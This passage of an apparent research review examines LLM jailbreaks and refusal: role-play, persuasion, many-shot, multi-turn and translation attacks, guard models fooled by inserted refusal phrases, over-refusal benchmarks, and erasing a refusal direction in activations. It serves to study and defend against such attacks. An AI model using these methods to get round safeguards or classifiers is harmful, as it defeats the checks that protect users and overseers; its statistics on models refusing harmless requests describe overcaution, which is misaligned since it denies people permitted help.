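Most attacks people shared online in 2023 were long role-play prompts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 attack prompts from forums and similar sites and took apart the one that scored highest across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2. This prompt casts the model as an amoral character who answers another character's questions. Yu and colleagues changed the characters' names, and cut back or removed the descriptions of the model's character as immoral, the statements that it never refuses, and the demand for detailed answers.

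Every request was for misinformation, and people graded the answers. Removing either the immoral character or the statements about never refusing cut the attack's success rate by almost half. Replacing the repeated statements with one short statement lowered it much less. Changing the names made little difference. Removing the demand for detail made the model refuse only slightly more often, but its worst answers contained less that an attacker could use.

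The attack keeps about half of its success without either the character description or the never-refuse statements, so Yu and colleagues go too far in calling them indispensable. They didn't add the parts to plain requests, so the experiment also can't show whether any of them would work alone. And they picked the original prompt as the best of 448, so some of its lead over the versions with parts removed was probably luck that wouldn't repeat in a retest.

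Their result seems to conflict with the role-play experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, in which the persona contributed less than the scenario or the closing instructions. But the personas have little in common. One is a character without morals, while the others belong to settings such as academic threat analysis or military intelligence. Statements about never refusing would also count as closing instructions in one scheme and as part of the character in the other.

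Taxonomies of attacks differ in what they classify:

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Whole prompts | Disguised intent, role play, structured answers, simulation of another AI, mixtures |
| Feng and colleagues | Sentences | Scene, character, task, output format, banned wording, sample dialogue, reminder, slot for the request |
| Pan and colleagues | Features of a prompt | 37 features, covering disguised text, hijacked tasks, invented settings and general properties such as length |
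| Sorokoletova and colleagues | Poetic devices | Sound and language, form, meaning |

Yu and colleagues' two coders agreed closely on which category each prompt belonged in. That makes the categories usable, but it doesn't show that a model's behaviour divides along the same lines. The categories also reflect the prompts in use at the time. Of the 448 prompts, 359 involved role play or the simulation of another AI, and verse has no obvious place in the scheme. A finding about "personas" covers only the kinds of text that someone labelled that way.

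### Changing who asks

Persuasive appeals can be much shorter than role-play prompts, so researchers can write controls that match them more closely. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles from the psychology of persuasion, including authority, shared identity and commitment to an earlier answer. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control of similar length, tone and context. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of principle, prompt version, model and substance, for a total of 126,000.

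The models complied in 35.3% of conversations that used the control prompts and 51.3% of those that used the persuasive ones. Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. All three were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and for some of them this reasoning included remarks that the user was flattering them.

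Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the prompt presented the person asking as a close relative instead of a stranger. This was an extreme case. Across all the models and substances combined, appeals to shared identity raised compliance from 23% to 45%. Meincke and colleagues also warn against ranking the persuasion principles, because the effects varied a lot with the wording.

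The design has two further limits. Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, so the results are weak evidence about requests that models refuse firmly. The largest effect, a rise from 47% to 83% for commitment, also came from a less well-matched comparison. In the example they give, the persuasive version includes an earlier, easier question that the model has answered, while the control contains only the final question. The earlier answer might work as a commitment, or it might simply establish that the conversation is about chemistry.

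An older test on GPT-4o mini found a much larger rise, from 33.4% to 72.1%. Newer models may well be harder to persuade, but the older test also used an easier request, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Long prompts and long conversations

Many-shot attacks fill a prompt with example exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether these attacks work because the model copies the pattern. They replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, ordinary prose or meaningless text, while keeping the total length constant. They used 50 clearly harmful requests and several Llama and Qwen models.

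On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless text worked too. The length of the prompt mattered more than the number or topics of the examples. Since these prompts contain nothing harmful to copy, copying can't be the whole explanation. A defence that only looks for harmful examples would miss them.

However, all of these prompts opened with an instruction that gave the model a secret role. When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, except when prompts approached the models' maximum length. The content of the examples may therefore matter little only when another part of the attack already causes much of its effect. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) also found conflicting evidence. On Llama-3.1-8B, random text had much less effect than text related to the request.

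Attacks can also build up over several messages. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that published methods of this kind combine a way of writing messages, a way of deciding when to change course and a number of tries, so a higher success rate doesn't show which of these was responsible. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) isolated the effect of the earlier messages. They took conversations in which an attack had succeeded, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies.

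In 111 successful five-message attacks, the shortest run of final messages that got as far as the full attack averaged 51% of the messages. For two-message attacks, the average was 73% under one attack method and 68% under another. Because that run must be either one message (50%) or both (100%), the final message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of cases, respectively.

This weakens the idea that such attacks depend on slowly wearing the model down. The attacker may still have needed the replies to the early messages to work out what to ask next. Chance could also exaggerate how much an attack can be shortened. If each possible ending is tried only once, a short one that succeeds by luck counts as sufficient.

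### Which findings recur?

Instructions about how to answer are the part that most clearly matters across attacks. They mattered in Wei and colleagues' controls, in the persona prompt and in Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play attacks. The pattern held when Chowdhury and colleagues added Qwen3-14B to their original three models. Adding the closing instructions to a scenario raised the success rate by an average of 53.7 points, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised it by 38.4, and adding a persona to both raised it by 12.4. As with the encoding attack, the parts worked mainly in combination.

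The effect of a whole attack is far less stable across models. The persona prompt that topped Yu and colleagues' ranking appears in Wei and colleagues' tests too, where it succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. Chowdhury and colleagues' four role-play attacks eliminated every refusal by Qwen3-14B on two sets of requests, although it had refused 99.4% and 69.8% of them when asked plainly. Llama-3.1-8B still refused up to 21% under the same attacks. (The system message also differed in these comparisons.)

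Qwen3-14B is also the only model on which Sorokoletova and colleagues took poems apart, so their result about poetic devices comes from a model whose refusals are easy to bypass. Verse also succeeds against other models, but perhaps for different reasons. Their finding about vocabulary is better supported by other work, because a single irrelevant alarming word increased refusals in all eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

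## Does refusal respond to harm or to wording?

Harmful requests usually contain alarming words, so a model that refuses them may be responding to the harm, the words or both. To tell which, researchers need to test the model on harmless requests that use alarming words and harmful requests that use neutral ones.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and private details about fictional characters. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts, worded as similarly as possible to the harmless questions. For example, one harmless question is how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and its counterpart is how to kill a person.

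Both questions contain "kill", so a model that refuses only one of them must be using more than that word. GPT-4 came close to this ideal in 2023, refusing all but one of the harmful questions and fully refusing 6.4% of the harmless ones. The chat version of Llama-2-70B, with its original system message, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that message, the rates were 14% and 15.6%. (Meta had stopped recommending the message after this and other criticism.)

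Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models had become too sensitive to particular words and phrases. Some partial refusals fit this well. When asked about ways of killing time at an airport, Llama-2 first declined to suggest anything harmful and then listed ways to pass the time. But GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details, and few of those questions contain an alarming word, so resemblance to a forbidden kind of request seems to matter too. Llama-2 also fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as video games. Its answers mostly acknowledged the context, so missing the harmless meaning can't explain those refusals.

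These models are old, and XSTest has become too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, noted that Llama-3-70B already answered nearly all of its 250 questions properly, so they automated the writing of harder ones. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with relatively few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and turn each one into five requests that should be harmless but still trigger refusals. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This left 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything.

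The voting passed 16% of the prompts that experts labeled harmful. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewrites were harmful, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the whole hard subset contains, and they are the kind that several models would refuse. Some of the "mistaken" refusals on the hard subset may therefore be correct.

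Across the 32 models tested in OR-Bench, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89. The models therefore differed mostly in how readily they refused, rather than in how well they distinguished harmful prompts from those that only looked harmful. Newer models tended to refuse fewer harmless prompts than older ones. But OR-Bench can't show which feature of a prompt caused a refusal, because its prompts differ in many ways at once.

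### Adding and replacing single words

Zhang and colleagues edited requests one word at a time. They took 130 harmful requests that all eight models had answered at least some of the time, and added an alarming word from a list of 99 to the end of each, where it had no role in the sentence. The models' refusal rates, which had been between 3% and 22%, rose by 10 to 49 points. The largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, went from 22% to 71%. Putting the word in the middle of the request raised refusal rates less, by 0 to 21 points.

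The models may have noticed that the word was out of place. In a separate conversation, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-4B to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. Even on requests where it could identify the word with more than 90% confidence, adding the word at the end raised refusal by 33 points.

When answering, however, the model treated stray words as part of the request. In a related test, the researchers added strongly alarming words to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words, and 98.6% of the refusals addressed the added word as something the user had asked for. A person would see the word as stray, but the model may have read it as making the request harmful, so it is less certain that the harm stayed the same.

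To find out whether different alarming words work in the same way, Zhang and colleagues combined each of 96 prompts with each of 24 pairs of words. Each pair had a harm word and a neutral word of the same length. They added the two words to the prompt in turn, recorded the model's activations just before the start of the answer, and subtracted one from the other. This cancels the effect of adding any word at all. They then split the difference *D* for prompt *p* and word pair *w* into four parts:

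*D*(*p*, *w*) = μ + *A*(*p*) + *B*(*w*) + *I*(*p*, *w*).

Here μ is the average shift across all 2,304 combinations, *A*(*p*) is the extra shift typical of that prompt, *B*(*w*) is the extra shift typical of that word pair, and *I*(*p*, *w*) is whatever remains. In Qwen3.5-4B, the average shift made up 30% of the total squared length and the differences between words made up only 15%, so the harm words had a lot in common.

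The shared shift also affects refusal. When the researchers added one and a half times each model's average shift to requests without a stray word, refusal rose by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting the same amount from requests with a stray word undid 41% to 92% of the rise the word had caused.

They next measured how far each of 71,583 words moved Qwen3.5-4B along this direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime moved it furthest towards refusal. Words describing a literary or playful style moved it furthest away from refusal, which fits the role of vocabulary in poetic attacks. A word's effect also depended on the prompt it was added to. Words about weapons, drugs and hacking ranked near the top when added to harmless prompts that the model already refused, but only around the middle when added to plainly innocuous ones.

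No class of reassuring words reliably lowered refusal, contrary to the researchers' guesses. They had picked 24 words in six classes, including authorisation, education, fiction and professional use. Words about containment raised refusal by 7.5 points. Explaining an attack by its reassuring words therefore requires first testing whether those words have any effect.

Stray words are unnatural, so Zhang and colleagues also replaced words that belonged in the sentence. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused, used the model's activations to find the word that contributed most to the refusal, and replaced it with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rates by no more than 2 points.

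Some of that fall came from changes in meaning. A language model that had not helped write the replacements compared the prompts and classified only 61% of the swaps as leaving the request the same. Among those swaps, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points, the safer estimate of the effect of wording.

The same test on refused harmful prompts lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points, or by 1 to 11 points where the request stayed the same. For a quarter of these prompts, every accurate synonym also had harmful associations, so swapping words could not separate harm from wording.

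Harmful and harmless XSTest questions that share the word "kill" produce different activations, which suggests that the models don't work like keyword filters. In every model, a randomly chosen harmful question lay further along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 94% of the time.

### Varying harm and alarming words separately

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, compared all four combinations of harm and alarming words. Kwon wrote a list of trigger words before looking at any answers, and used it to sort harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, into those with and without a listed word. The harmless alarming prompts came from XSTest, and the harmless plain ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. There were 120 prompts in each group. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is far smaller than a commercial assistant. It refused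 these shares of the prompts:

| | With alarming words | Without alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm, and that alarming words have a smaller effect, visible only on harmless prompts. A probe for harm in the model's activations supports the idea that the words have a separate effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave the harmful prompts an average score of 0.98 and the harmless prompts with alarming words only 0.23, yet the model refused more than half of those harmless prompts.

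As Kwon points out, the 51-point gap between the two harmless groups probably overstates the effect of alarming words, because XSTest and Alpaca differ in other ways too. The two harmful groups are easier to compare because they come from the same source. But they contain different requests rather than two wordings of the same request, and "without alarming words" only means without a word from the list. One request in that group explicitly mentions insider trading, which is a crime.

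Alarming words also can't raise a refusal rate that is already 100%, so Kwon repeated the comparison on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. It refused 66% of the harmful requests with alarming words, 59% of those without, and 12% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. Harm again made a much bigger difference than the words did.

### Do the two results conflict?

Zhang and colleagues found that single words had large effects on whether eight models refused harmful requests, while Kwon found no effect in one model and a small one in another. One possible explanation is that models already refuse almost all plainly harmful requests, so wording can't make a visible difference there as it could with borderline requests.

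To check this, suppose an alarming word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of refusal, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the refusal rate. The jump from 22% to 71% in Qwen3.5-27B corresponds to an addition of about 2.2. A regression on Kwon's four groups also gives alarming words a coefficient of 2.20, which may be a coincidence. The table shows the effect of this addition at different starting rates.

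| Refusal rate without the word | Refusal rate with the word |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15% |
| 22% | 71% |
| 59% | 93% |
| 90% | 98.7% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

A change in wording that raises the refusal rate for a borderline request by 49 percentage points would add less than one point for a request that the model already refuses 99% of the time. The 100% ceiling on refusal rates could therefore have hidden the effect of alarming words on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

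It can't explain the result for SmolLM2. The same effect should have raised the refusal rate from 59% to 93%, but the rate with alarming words was only 66%. If each group again had 120 prompts, the 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. That range includes zero but falls well short of the expected 34-point increase.

A refusal rate near 100% has little room to rise, but it can still fall. Qwen3.5-4B refused 98.6% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, yet replacing one word in prompts that it refused lowered its refusal rate by 11 points. If alarming words were causing the refusals of Kwon's requests, the model should have answered some of the requests without them. Since the model still refused them, either those requests were so blunt that it would have refused them in almost any words, or other words had the same effect as the listed ones.

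Redundancy may explain more of the difference. The alarming word in an ordinary harmful request usually repeats what the rest of the sentence conveys, so a similar request without it is still plainly harmful, whereas a stray alarming word introduces a new topic. The models may also differ, since SmolLM2 refused far fewer of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts than Qwen2.5-1.5B did. Because Kwon compared different requests, the group without listed words could have contained more serious ones, which would mask an effect of wording.

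The two findings are compatible. Kwon found that a model could refuse blunt requests without the listed words, while Zhang and colleagues found that one alarming word was often enough to make a model refuse a borderline request.

To find out how much the ceiling explains, researchers could write requests at several levels of harm and word each one both bluntly and neutrally. For the levels, they could follow *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), which uses five requests about money, as similar in form as possible, ranging from setting a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. The paper's pairs of harmful and harmless requests also show that wording is hard to control. In one pair, the harmful request contains "embezzle", while the harmless one is about handling an employer's funds honestly.

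People who don't know the purpose of the experiment would need to confirm that the blunt and neutral versions ask for the same thing. Swapping an unimportant word would show how often a trivial edit changes the answer. If the ceiling is the whole explanation, the gap in refusals between the two versions should be widest where the model refuses about half the time, and almost disappear where it refuses nearly always or nearly never. If redundancy is the explanation, the gap should be small at every level, but stray words should still increase refusal on the same requests. Researchers would need about 380 independent answers to each version to distinguish 66% from 59% by two standard errors.

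### The same request in another form, language or script

Changing a request's grammar, such as putting it into the past tense, can also remove a refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compares the same content written as an assertion, as a question, and as a question followed by explicit agreement. The third version makes the same claim as the first and expresses the same attitude to it. In 13 selected cases, the model refused only the assertion. When the researchers restored the difference between the activations for the first and third versions, refusal returned in 12 of the 13. Because they chose cases with this pattern, the result shows that form alone can matter but doesn't measure how often it does.

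Translating a request changes all its words but ideally not its harm. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) paired 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure and length, and translated both sets into 18 languages. They also tried translating only the words that made a request harmful, respelling the translation in another alphabet, and translating back and forth to make the phrasing less natural. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

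After plain translation, Llama's average attack success rate was about 8% in five languages with plenty of training text, including English and Chinese. It was 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. Respelling had a large effect even in languages that the models handled well. Aya's rate for Korean was 14% in Korean script and 98% in Latin letters, and Llama's rate for Hindi rose from 15% to 99%. Only the spelling changed, so the increase must have come from the spelling itself or from how much of the respelled text the model could still understand.

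Ifebi and colleagues counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success. Nearly all of the apparent success of Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack vanished once the judge looked for useful harmful content. So the high rates in *Minionese* show that refusals disappeared, but many of the answers may have contained nothing harmful.

A model may also stop refusing because it didn't understand the request. For Yoruba and Zulu, probes on the later layers barely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the models may not have detected any harm. Checking whether the models still give useful answers to the harmless counterparts after the same change could help settle this.

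On Qwen, the success rate for Scottish Gaelic was 90% after translation but 0% after respelling in Latin letters. Scottish Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet, so respelling should have changed very little. This suggests a problem with the procedure.

Translating only the harmful words worked across a wider range of languages. With those words in Yoruba and the rest of the sentence in English, the success rate was 82% on Llama and 62% on Aya. This could mean that refusal depends on recognising the harmful words, or that the models couldn't interpret the request.

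### Naming a person in the prompt

Models can also mistakenly refuse prompts that don't ask for anything harmful. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked models how a particular kind of person would classify a text. They used 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The tasks were to judge how offensive or polite a text was, or whether one sentence followed from another. With 16 open models and nine phrasings of each task, there were too many combinations to test in full, so the researchers sampled ten versions of the prompt for each text.

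On average, the models refused 14.7% of the prompts about offensiveness, 5.6% of those about politeness and 1.4% of those about logic. For the two more sensitive tasks, the average refusal rate also varied by persona. It was 14.7% when the prompt named a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person.

In a statistical comparison of four factors, the model had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing. Llama-2-13B refused 87% of the prompts about offensiveness, while the much newer Llama-3.2-3B refused 0.1%. Newer Qwen models also refused less. Refusals rose in Google's Gemma models, from 0.2% in Gemma-7B to 13.2% in Gemma-2-9B, and nearly all of the newer model's refusals disappeared when the prompt named no persona. A study of one old model could easily have exaggerated the effect of personas in general.

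Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues interpret the differences as a sign of bias, with vulnerable groups more likely to meet refusals. The high rate for White personas fits this poorly and suggests that any mention of race can trigger refusal. Some refusals may also be reasonable, since a model that declines to say what a Black person would find offensive may be avoiding a stereotype rather than mistaking the request for a dangerous one. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases at the start of each answer, which can't distinguish these reasons. Several models also refused more often when they could explain their answers than when they had to give a label.

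The prompt names a persona whose opinion the model should predict. This differs from role-play attacks, which tell the model to play a character and tend to reduce refusal.

### Guard models that trust a refusal phrase

Developers often add a guard model, a separate classifier that takes a request and the assistant's answer and labels the answer harmful or harmless. A guard model can also rely on wording. An answer that opens with a refusal and then helps with a crime is still harmful, but the typical examples used to train a guard model may not include one like it.

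Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found almost no refusals labeled harmful in two widely used training sets. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled harmless. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. This is probably because developers collect harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without safety training, which don't.

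The researchers then inserted a refusal phrase into harmful answers without changing anything else. They tested nine guard models, trying three refusal phrases on each answer and, as a control, three unrelated or neutral sentences. The table shows the percentage of 282 harmful answers for which at least one of the three changed the verdict from harmful to harmless when placed at the start.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal phrases | Control sentences |
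|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Any inserted sentence can disturb a guard model, so it is important that the control received the same three tries. For WildGuard-7B, nearly all of the effect came from the refusal's meaning. More complete refusals changed more verdicts. A fragment with no refusal changed none, a bare statement of inability changed 4.6%, a full sentence declining the request changed 21.4%, and the same sentence with an apology changed 37.7%.

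The pattern across guard models fits the explanation based on training data. The Aegis2 set includes 5,200 extra harmless answers that offer alternatives, explain dangers or steer the conversation elsewhere, so harmlessness in that set is less closely tied to refusal phrases. But the guards differ in architecture and training method too. Isolating the cause would require training the same guard twice, once with harmful answers that contain refusals and once without them.

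This weakness also affects research, because researchers often use guard models as judges. *Minionese* used WildGuard. In Feng, Zang and colleagues' tests, at least one of the three phrases changed WildGuard-7B's label from compliance to refusal for 51.5% of harmful answers. A study that uses WildGuard to count refusals could miss answers that open with a refusal but then provide the help anyway.

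To repair the guards, Feng, Zang and colleagues found attention heads and neurons that contributed to the mistake and switched them off permanently, without retraining. Phrases at the start of an answer then changed the verdict 3.4% of the time, down from 16.4%, on average across seven guards. The guards could still recognise real refusals, and their overall accuracy at detecting harmful answers barely changed.

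The repair also worked when the phrase came at the end of the answer. The average fell from 12.2% to 2.8%, even though the researchers had used only phrases at the start to choose what to switch off. The repair also worked on two other test sets. But the researchers used the same three phrases to build the repair and to measure these results, so the figures don't show how well it would work against a refusal worded differently.

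## How much of refusal runs through one internal direction?

Zhang and colleagues added alarming words to prompts and found that very different words moved a model's activations in a similar direction. Moving the activations directly also changed how often the model refused. In the best-known result of this kind, from 2024, Arditi and colleagues found one direction that mattered for refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Erasing that direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

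According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the blog post that preceded the team's paper, the researchers first tried to trace refusal to individual neurons and attention heads. They found the rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request produce one common signal partway through the model and that this signal triggers refusal. If so, erasing the signal should block refusal, and adding it should cause refusal.

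### Finding, removing and adding a direction

To find a candidate direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and average the activations for each set. The difference between the averages is

*d* = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

Dividing *d* by its length gives a direction *r* of length 1. For any activation *x*, the dot product *x*·*r* measures how far *x* lies along *r*. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that amount:

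*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*.

Researchers instead add a multiple of *r* to steer the model towards refusal. Arditi and colleagues matched the amount to the average they measured on harmful requests.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmless average is (4, −3) and the harmful average is (7, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives *r* = (0.6, 0.8).

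A harmful request has the activation (8, 4). Its component along *r* = (0.6, 0.8) is 8 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 8. Subtracting 8*r* = (4.8, 6.4) leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose component along *r* is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. The subtraction doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to *r*.

A harmless request has the activation (3, −1), with a component of 1 along *r*. Adding 5*r* = (3, 4) moves it to (6, 3) and raises that component to 6, slightly more than the harmful average's component of 5.

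The harmless average in this example has a component of exactly zero, so removal leaves it at (4, −3) and moves the harmful average from (7, 1) to the same point. Real models come close to this. In a reply collected in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, Arditi explains that most harmless prompts have a component of about zero along the refusal direction, while harmful ones have a large positive component. Arditi gives this as one reason removal works so well. If harmless prompts normally had a component of 10 and harmful ones 15, removal would push both groups far from their usual positions and probably disrupt ordinary answers too.

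### What the two tests establish

Arditi and colleagues tested removing the direction on 100 harmful instructions. They checked the answers for stock refusal phrases and also had a safety classifier judge the content, so avoiding the word "sorry" was not enough to count as complying. Adding the direction produced some strange refusals. Gemma 7B, asked for five books about machine learning, declined, saying that such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful. According to the blog post, the team picked each direction only for how well removing it suppressed refusal, so they had not selected it for its ability to cause refusal when added.

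A small replication on Llama-3.1-8B, *refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, got similar results. With the direction removed, a list of refusal phrases flagged only 3 of 100 answers to harmful requests, and all three were wrongly flagged, including one that contained the words "cannot be overstated". With the direction added, the model refused 99 of 100 harmless requests, up from none.

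In these experiments, the researchers both increased and decreased refusal by changing the activations. This shows that the direction has a causal influence on refusal, which a probe could not establish.

They don't show what the direction represents. The harmful and harmless sets differ in harm, but also in topic, in vocabulary and in whether the model is about to refuse, and the difference between their averages mixes all of these. If harmful requests produce one signal for harm and another for refusing, the difference will point somewhere between them, and removing it will weaken both. The blog post makes no claim about the meaning of the direction, which might be "harm", "danger" or something that people can't interpret. (Later researchers did separate a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction.)

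Some evidence suggests that the direction carries more than refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, removed it from seven models and tested them on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. All seven scored lower, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 61.1 to 52.8. The researchers then searched for a direction whose removal would suppress refusal with fewer side effects. Removing that direction instead lowered Gemma's score only to 56.7, so part of what the first direction carried was not needed for refusal.

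The experiments also can't show that refusal depends only on this direction. Like one part of the joint attack, the direction may be one of several signals that refusal requires. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later recalled thinking it was standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to a single direction. If that's right, finding one for refusal was to be expected and is weak evidence that refusal is unusually simple.

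### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a missing attachment or a question nobody could answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

They compared the directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions of length 1. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they are at right angles. On Gemma-2-9B, directions for different kinds of request typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions calculated from different samples of the same kind of request had similarities of about 0.96 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between kinds.

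Next, they removed a direction derived from harmful requests and tested the model on 47 prompts of each kind, all of which it had originally refused. The table shows the results for Gemma and how similar each kind's direction is to the one for general harmful requests.

| Kind of request | Cosine similarity | Still refused after removal |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 1.00 | 11% |
| Help with crime | 0.73 | 0% |
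| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% |
| Other safety concerns | 0.66 | 15% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0% |
| XSTest requests | 0.63 | 4% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 0.31 | 45% |
| Tasks the model can't perform | 0.30 | 45% |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 0.23 | 45% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 34% |

Refusals related to safety or content policy almost disappeared, while a third to nearly half of other refusals survived. The loss of the rest suggests that these other refusals also have some connection to the safety direction.

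Some of the remaining refusals may not be refusals in the ordinary sense. A model with no tendency to refuse would still have to say that it can't summarise an article the user forgot to attach. Joad and colleagues counted refusals with an automatic classifier. When they checked it against people, it had labelled some requests for clarification as refusals, while the people disagreed among themselves.

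The typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 is also hard to interpret. For most kinds of refused request, Joad and colleagues calculated the direction by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts from the average for that kind. The averages for any two of these kinds and for the harmless prompts form a triangle, and both directions start from the harmless corner. If the three corners are equally far apart, the angle there is 60 degrees and the cosine similarity is 0.5, even if the two kinds of request have nothing special in common. The wide spread of values, from −0.06 to 0.92, is more informative than the typical value.

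### Why addition hides differences

Joad and colleagues also steered the models along each of the 11 directions, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that the model initially refused half of each group. At full strength, steering along any of the directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones.

The weaker settings are more useful for comparing directions, because at the stronger ones nearly everything was refused. Steering along the direction for help with crime made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as human needed twice the strength to get almost the same result, 100% and 66%. This supports the researchers' description of steering as a single control knob, with some directions needing more strength to produce a similar effect. Among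 the exceptions, the direction for incomplete requests left refusal rates almost unchanged on Qwen-7B.

Two directions can have the same effect when added, even if erasing one leaves most of the other intact. Suppose only the component along *r* matters, and a researcher adds a direction *s* whose cosine similarity with *r* is 0.5. Each unit of *s* adds half a unit along *r*, so adding twice as much *s* has the same effect as adding *r* itself. But erasing *r* from a unit of *s* leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87.

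The choice of direction did affect the reasons the models gave for refusing. Gemma declined all 25 test requests by citing its own limitations when steered along the direction for impossible tasks. A model steered this way answered a prompt about how to steal money from an old lady by saying that it had no body. Steering along the direction for general harmful requests produced 25 refusals that all cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker on Llama, where steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as human most often produced safety refusals.

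The most striking evidence for separate mechanisms is also the least reliable. Joad and colleagues removed each of the 11 directions in turn and tested the models on a mixture of all kinds of refused request. On Gemma, removing any one direction eliminated at most 14% of refusals, and usually under 2%. They interpret this as poor transfer from one kind of refusal to another. But removing the direction for professional advice eliminated no refusals at all, even though the mixture included requests for professional advice, so that result can't show that the kinds are separate. When the direction for general harmful requests was estimated from different prompts in the same collection, the share of refusals eliminated rose from 1.8% to 75.8%, so much of the failure probably comes from how the directions were estimated.

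The better-performing direction, which gives a fairer comparison, removed 95.7% of Gemma's safety and content-policy refusals but only 25% of its refusals of the four other kinds. On Llama-3-8B, a direction built from the same set of prompts removed 64.5% and 53.3% respectively, a much smaller gap. The kinds of refusal may therefore be more separate in some models than in others.

### Matching the requests

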